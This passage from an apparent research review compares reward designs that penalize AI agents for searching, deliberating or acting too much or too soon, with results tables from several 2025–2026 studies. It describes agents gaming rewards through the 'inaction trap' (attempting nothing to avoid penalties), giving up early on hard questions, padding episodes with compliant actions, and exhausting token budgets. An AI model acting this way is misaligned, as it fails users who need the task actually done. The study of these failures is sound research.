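| 3B, GRPO | 0.404 (1.43) | 0.444 (1.01) | 0.312 (1.80) | 0.365 (1.39) |
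| 7B, PPO | 0.449 (3.28) | 0.446 (1.04) | 0.380 (3.74) | 0.383 (1.46) |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.399 (1.70) | 0.444 (0.99) | 0.341 (2.11) | 0.366 (1.01) |

OTC reduced searches in every case, by up to 68%. With PPO, accuracy fell for the smaller model, while the drop for the larger one was negligible. The conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, describes accuracy as comparable "especially for the larger models". With GRPO, accuracy rose, perhaps because OTC also delayed the early collapse that Wang and colleagues saw in GRPO training.

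The 68% reduction probably overstates the effect of the reward. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the model to make every search count. The Search-R1 model in that comparison searched more than three times per question, close to the limit of four. Xu and colleagues' PPO model, which was not penalized for searching, averaged about two searches on the same two tests and was at least as accurate.

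On questions that need several facts, an agent can search too little. For the larger model, OTC with GRPO averaged 0.94 searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA and scored 0.311, while Search-R1 with GRPO averaged 2.52 searches and scored 0.340. OTC with PPO averaged 1.87 searches and scored 0.363, which suggests that the best number of searches was between those two averages.

Results with code execution are harder to interpret. *AdaTIR* (2026) compared methods for limiting how often a small model runs code to solve mathematics problems, and reported that OTC consistently lost accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment with a model of that size, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. That is also a relative drop of 14%, but it is a difference of only one problem out of 30.

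The minimum n is also an unreliable estimate of how many searches a question needs. If one rollout guesses the answer correctly without searching, n becomes 0, and a careful answer with one search earns at most 0.87 from then on. *CARE-PO* (2026) argues that the minimum shifts as the policy changes because it comes from the policy's own samples. If the model starts guessing more often, it will make more lucky guesses, which lower the minimum on more questions.

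### LightSearcher: fewer searches, with written advice

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also record the fewest searches that have led to a right answer and penalize only searches beyond that number. A response in the wrong format earns −1. Otherwise the reward is

0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × max(0, m − n))

The second term applies only if F1 is at least 0.8. For right answers, LightSearcher's reward is similar to that of OTC's GRPO version, since both give the full reward at the minimum number of searches and less above it, but LightSearcher penalizes the first extra search more heavily.

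The method differs more in its training prompts than in its reward. Every five steps, a language model compares successful and unsuccessful rollouts and writes advice, such as to search for specific details once the key subjects are clear. The training program adds this advice to the prompt, along with one successful example. The finished agent doesn't need the advice.

On four tests, LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch. It was more accurate on two and slightly less accurate on the other two. Lan and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested each version on HotpotQA. The scores below are F1 percentages.

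| Training | F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| With the search penalty | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| With advice and examples | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| With all three | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The search penalty alone halved the number of searches and lowered accuracy, even though it applied only to searches beyond the recorded minimum. When Lan and colleagues removed only the advice, the agent averaged 1.18 searches, and they describe it as too conservative to retrieve information it needed. The advice and examples raised accuracy by more than the penalty lowered it, so a reader who saw only the full method's results could easily credit the penalty with preserving accuracy.

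Even the full LightSearcher method may stop searching early on hard questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four tests, it averaged 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. ReSearch searched more on questions it got wrong, averaging 2.39 searches compared with 2.23 on those it got right.

*SAAS* (2026) tries to avoid this by first estimating whether the model needs to search to answer a question. If it doesn't, every search lowers the reward for a right answer. If it does, only searches beyond a minimum number lower the reward. If the evidence is unclear, there is no penalty. The estimate can't rely on the model's own judgement, because Wu (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that models often misjudge whether they need a tool and whether it would help. Simple predictors trained on the models' internal activations led to better decisions for most of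 the open-source models tested.

### WebSeer: a discount for resubmitted answers

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, wanted agents to search more, because they found that agents often settled for a plausible answer too soon. Their agent can search the web, read pages and run code. During training, it can also submit an answer, see its F1 score and continue working if the score is too low. The reward for correctness is

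r × α^T

where r is the F1 score, T is the number of submissions and α is a discount of at most 1. With α = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.9 on the first submission, 0.81 on the second and 0.73 on the third. Repeated guessing therefore costs something, but ten searches before the first submission cost nothing unless the response becomes too long. For that, He and colleagues use a gradual length penalty like DAPO's.

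Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on examples in which an agent checks and revises its answers. The table gives accuracy, with average tool calls in brackets. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. All versions could submit only one answer during the test.

| Training | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% (3.57) | 65.4% (3.76) |
| Fine-tuning | 68.8% (13.43) | 76.2% (10.82) |
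| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with one submission | 67.3% (7.38) | 76.0% (6.15) |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with several submissions | 70.9% (7.91) | 78.9% (8.61) |

Fine-tuning tripled or nearly quadrupled the number of calls, and reinforcement learning then reduced it. The length penalty is a more likely cause of that reduction than the discount for resubmission, which can't be the main reason because calls fell even further when the agent could submit only once. Allowing several submissions improved accuracy, perhaps because the agent could learn from correcting a wrong answer within the same rollout.

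More tool calls did not help every model. Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls on HotpotQA from 2.95 to 9.23, but its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model also made about three times as many calls and lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA but gained 8.1 on SimpleQA. When He and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the smaller models improved little and often became unstable, writing repetitive text and malformed tool calls.

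## Penalties for acting too early or too late in multi-step tasks

Some of WebSeer's smaller models made three times as many tool calls and became less accurate, while several penalties on searching left agents without information they needed. Both are errors of timing. An action is hasty if the agent takes it before meeting a precondition or getting the necessary evidence, such as phoning a bank without the customer's account number. An action is excessive if it repeats or continues something that has stopped helping, such as a fifth call to someone who did not answer the first four.

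Penalizing only one of these errors can cause the other. Suppose an agent's program has a 50% chance of working, and one more test would raise that to 60%. If the reward for a working program is 1 and the penalty for a test is 0.15, the agent gets more reward on average by submitting at once. If there is no penalty for tests but a penalty of 2 for a failed submission, the average reward is −0.5 for submitting now and −0.2 for submitting after the test. The agent then does best by never submitting, which gives a reward of 0.

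Penalizing excessive tool use can lead a model to use tools too little. *CARE-PO* reports that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward making no tool calls partway through training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can stop a model from trying tools before it has learned when they help.

A penalty can also grow more slowly as a task gets longer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent, gives the formula

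C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of x cost 2 in total, the next 5 cost another 2, and so do the 7 after that. An extra step therefore costs less on a task that already needs many. The agent learned to make several tool calls in parallel, which saves turns without giving up information.

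### RLVP: penalties for checkable mistakes

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) wanted agents to follow rules that do not affect whether a task succeeds. An agent that phones a company outside business hours may still settle a dispute, so an outcome reward does not discourage the call. They tested their method on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Two of the rules address hasty actions by requiring agents to verify a precondition before acting and to read a file before changing it. Another addresses excessive action by forbidding agents from repeating a request immediately after a refusal.

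A program checks every action against the rules. It applies a penalty of −λ to the tokens of an action that breaks a rule, and a credit of +β to the tokens of one that meets an outstanding requirement. The outcome reward still applies to the whole rollout. Training normalizes the two signals separately before combining them. Li and Shi also start with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules.

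Trained with the outcome reward alone, a 4-billion-parameter model solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, almost all episodes had no violations and success stayed high. The agent took about as many actions as before, so it had not avoided violations by becoming passive.

Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands, and penalized destructive ones such as deleting a directory. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The agent completed 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% under the outcome reward alone. That gap is within the variation between runs, but with so few successes, the test is weak evidence of how much the penalty would hurt a more capable agent's performance.

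### The inaction trap

Li and Shi tested the effect of a penalty alone by training a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. They penalized steps that caused errors and gave no reward for finishing. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing, a problem Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

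In an invented example, an agent should verify a customer's identity before calling a bank. It earns 1 for a success and 0.2 for verification, and loses 0.5 for a violation. An agent that tries to verify first breaks a rule in one episode out of five.

| | Do nothing | Call at once | Verify, then call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Average violations | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
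| Penalty only | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Outcome reward and penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Outcome reward, penalty and credit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Outcome reward and penalty, impossible task | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| All three, impossible task | 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

With the penalty alone, the agent does best by doing nothing. The outcome reward corrects this only if the agent sometimes succeeds. On a task it always fails, rollouts differ only in their penalties, so doing nothing is again best. A smaller penalty would not help in plain GRPO, because normalization would magnify it.

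With the credit, verifying and then calling is better than doing nothing even on the impossible task, but verifying and then stopping would be better still, earning 0.2. An agent could therefore learn to keep preparing and never act. Li and Shi saw a mild form of this on file-editing tasks, where episodes filled up with excess compliant actions if the shaping terms stayed on too long.

Even with a credit for progress added to the penalty for Lean errors, two of three runs failed, while none of the versions without a penalty did. Unlike a ban on calls outside business hours, this penalty discouraged something the model needed to do, because errors are a normal part of searching for a proof.

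Still, the trap may also occur with better-chosen penalties. In a customer-service test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a rule penalty without the credit reduced violations, and Li and Shi call it decisive in every run. But average success was 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Three runs would give those figures if one always succeeded and the other two never did.

### When following the rules doesn't help

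In an airline customer-service test, general rules, such as confirming before a risky action, led to the same collapse within a few training steps. The agent stopped taking risky actions. More specific rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented the collapse. But they did no better than the outcome reward alone, because they showed whether a change was valid but not which change the customer wanted.

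Li and Shi advise developers to penalize only what an agent does, never what it fails to do. That seems too broad, since Xu and colleagues penalized missing answers and this stopped search agents from leaving questions unanswered. It matters more whether the easiest way to avoid the penalty also helps with the task, as answering a question does but refusing to act does not.

An agent also cannot learn from rewards to meet a precondition that it never tries to meet. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so it never earned the reward for reading it. Every method based on rewards alone failed, while a single demonstration led to success on every new example.

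The number of checks an agent runs can overstate how deeply it deliberates, as token counts can. In an experiment on software bugs, an 8-billion-parameter agent fixed essentially none of them, so the outcome reward had nothing to reinforce, and the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. Adding penalties and credits raised that to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, and raised the number of tests it ran to 7.6 and 12.9, but the agent still fixed nothing. Some of the increase in testing was inevitable because training rewarded running tests, and a test adds little to deliberation if the agent cannot use the result.

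### A penalty for learning nothing new

Penalizing excess can sometimes also reduce haste. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it away. The agent lost 1/40 of the success reward whenever an action produced an observation that had already appeared in that episode.

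If every action with an unmet precondition produces the same failure message, the penalty applies to every such failure after the first, even if the agent tries a different action each time. Doing nothing usually doesn't avoid the penalty either, because an action that changes nothing tends to return a message the agent has already seen.

Dupty and colleagues compared two runs after 100 training steps, identical except that only one used the penalty. The share of repeated observations was 37.0% with the penalty and 59.3% without it, and the share of actions whose preconditions were met was 82.4% rather than 68.0%. The agent trained with the penalty also visited 6.2 distinct locations per episode instead of 4.7 and found the target object more often. A count of steps or tokens would not show that it searched more widely and wasted fewer steps. However, the penalty also applies to a second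 look that usefully confirms nothing has changed.

### A reasoning controller with a two-sided budget

In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalized both stopping too early and using too many tokens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to guide a separate reasoning model that did not change during training. Before each step, the controller receives the remaining token budget. It then chooses one of seven strategies, such as exploring, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the step, for example "Wait, let me verify".

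If b is the share of the budget left at the end, negative when the model has overspent, the reward is

- right answer: 1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0)
- wrong answer: −0.5 × |b|

| Budget used | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 150% | 0.75 | −0.25 |

There is no penalty for missing the budget by less than 10%. An early answer is penalized only if it is wrong. Without this penalty for unused budget, an early wrong answer would earn 0 and a late one would earn less, so the model could avoid a negative reward by giving up early on a hard question.

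Xia and colleagues tested this by removing that penalty. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the average number of tokens in brackets. The controller had learned from examples before reinforcement learning began.

| Budget in tokens | Before reinforcement learning | Overspending penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
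| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

With only the overspending penalty, the system stopped at about 5,500 tokens even when it had more than twice as many available. At the three largest budgets, it scored 9 to 17 points lower than the controller did before reinforcement learning. This is the clearest evidence here that penalizing one error produces the other. Adding the second penalty mostly prevented this loss, and the controller trained with both scored slightly above the original at some budgets and slightly below it at others.

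Under this reward, a model that cannot solve a question still gets the highest reward by using up its budget, whatever it writes. The same incentive led to repetition under Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward.

A further test by Xia and colleagues shows that the choice of steps matters more than their length. They replaced the original controller's strategies with random ones, which led the system to check or explore at the wrong moment. At a budget of 9,997 tokens, the system then wrote 11,448 tokens instead of 8,693, but accuracy fell from 56.7% to 41.3%.

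### STAC: changing plans too soon or too late

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which the model decides at every turn whether to keep its current subgoal, such as heating an object, or replace it. The model can err by dropping a subgoal too soon or by keeping it after it has stopped helping.

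Their method, STAC, changes the advantage of that decision:

new advantage = A − 0.1 × c_early − 0.1 × c_late

Here A is the ordinary advantage. The penalty c_early is 1 if the agent replaces a subgoal after a single turn, and c_late is 1 if it keeps one that has already lasted at least eight turns. Each is 0 otherwise. The agent must either keep or replace its subgoal, so it cannot avoid both penalties by doing nothing. The penalties come after normalization, so normalization cannot magnify them.

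Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with each penalty alone and with both together. The table gives averages over three runs, and its two middle columns are shares of all turns.

| Costs applied | Success | Replaced too soon | Kept too long | Average subgoal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 turns |
| Early replacement only | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 turns |
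| Late keeping only | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 turns |
| Both | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 turns |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty for replacing subgoals too early. With that penalty alone, the agent seemed to keep subgoals too long more often, as expected, but the increase could be due to chance, and the rate fell slightly on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three runs were also too few to establish that using both penalties gives higher success than using the early penalty alone. The evidence for penalizing both errors is therefore weaker here than in the controller experiment.

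The gain over the original agent was clearer. Success on WebShop rose from 61.4% to 69.3%, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld. But when Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised both coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, ALFWorld success fell to 87.5% even though violations kept falling. Some subgoals do take only one turn, and others need more than eight.

In more than half of its turns, the original agent replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Success rose when the agent did this less often. STAC measures how long a plan lasts rather than how many tokens the agent writes, so it shows only that frequent replanning is not the same as deeper deliberation.

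### Training as if thinking took no time

An agent can also learn to deliberate too long when training does not account for the time deliberation takes. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in a small test without a language model. Their agent used a table of estimated values to choose among five modes of deliberation, which took from 0.2 to 5 seconds. Each task had a deadline of 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. The agent received a reward of 4 for success and −2 for failure or a missed deadline.

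The chance of success was 1/(1 + e^(3.5u − a)), where the difficulty u ranged from 0 to 1 and a rose from 0 for the fastest mode to 3.2 for the slowest. At medium difficulty, the fastest mode succeeded 15% of the time and the slowest 81%. One agent trained in a setting where deliberation took time, and another trained as if it were instantaneous. The table shows how both performed when deliberation took time.

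| | Trained with the clock running | Trained as if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Used the slowest mode | 21.2% | 93.6% |
| Missed the deadline | 0% | 79.0% |
| Succeeded | 46.7% | 16.1% |

When the agents had to complete ten tasks in a row, time spent on early tasks left less for later ones, and the success rates were 50.1% and 8.4%.

These figures follow almost directly from the setup. The slowest mode can meet only the 8-second deadline, so an agent that always used it would miss about 80% of deadlines. The setup also made slower deliberation more accurate, so the test cannot show whether more thinking helps a language model. It shows only that an agent will overuse deep deliberation if training does not penalize the time it takes.

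In a separate experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens stated in the prompt. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was right and within the budget, and 0 otherwise. At the 1,000-token budget, 73.3% of answers met both conditions, compared with 28.4% for a model trained for correctness alone with an 8,000-token limit. Average length fell from 1,892 tokens to 421, while accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 76.5%.

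This reward penalizes responses only for being too long, but it did not cause the large loss of accuracy seen with the one-sided controller. This is probably because a wrong answer received a reward of 0 at any length, so the model could not avoid a penalty by giving up early on a hard question. Most of the text the model stopped writing was unnecessary for these problems, though accuracy alone cannot show whether the model cut restatements or checks.
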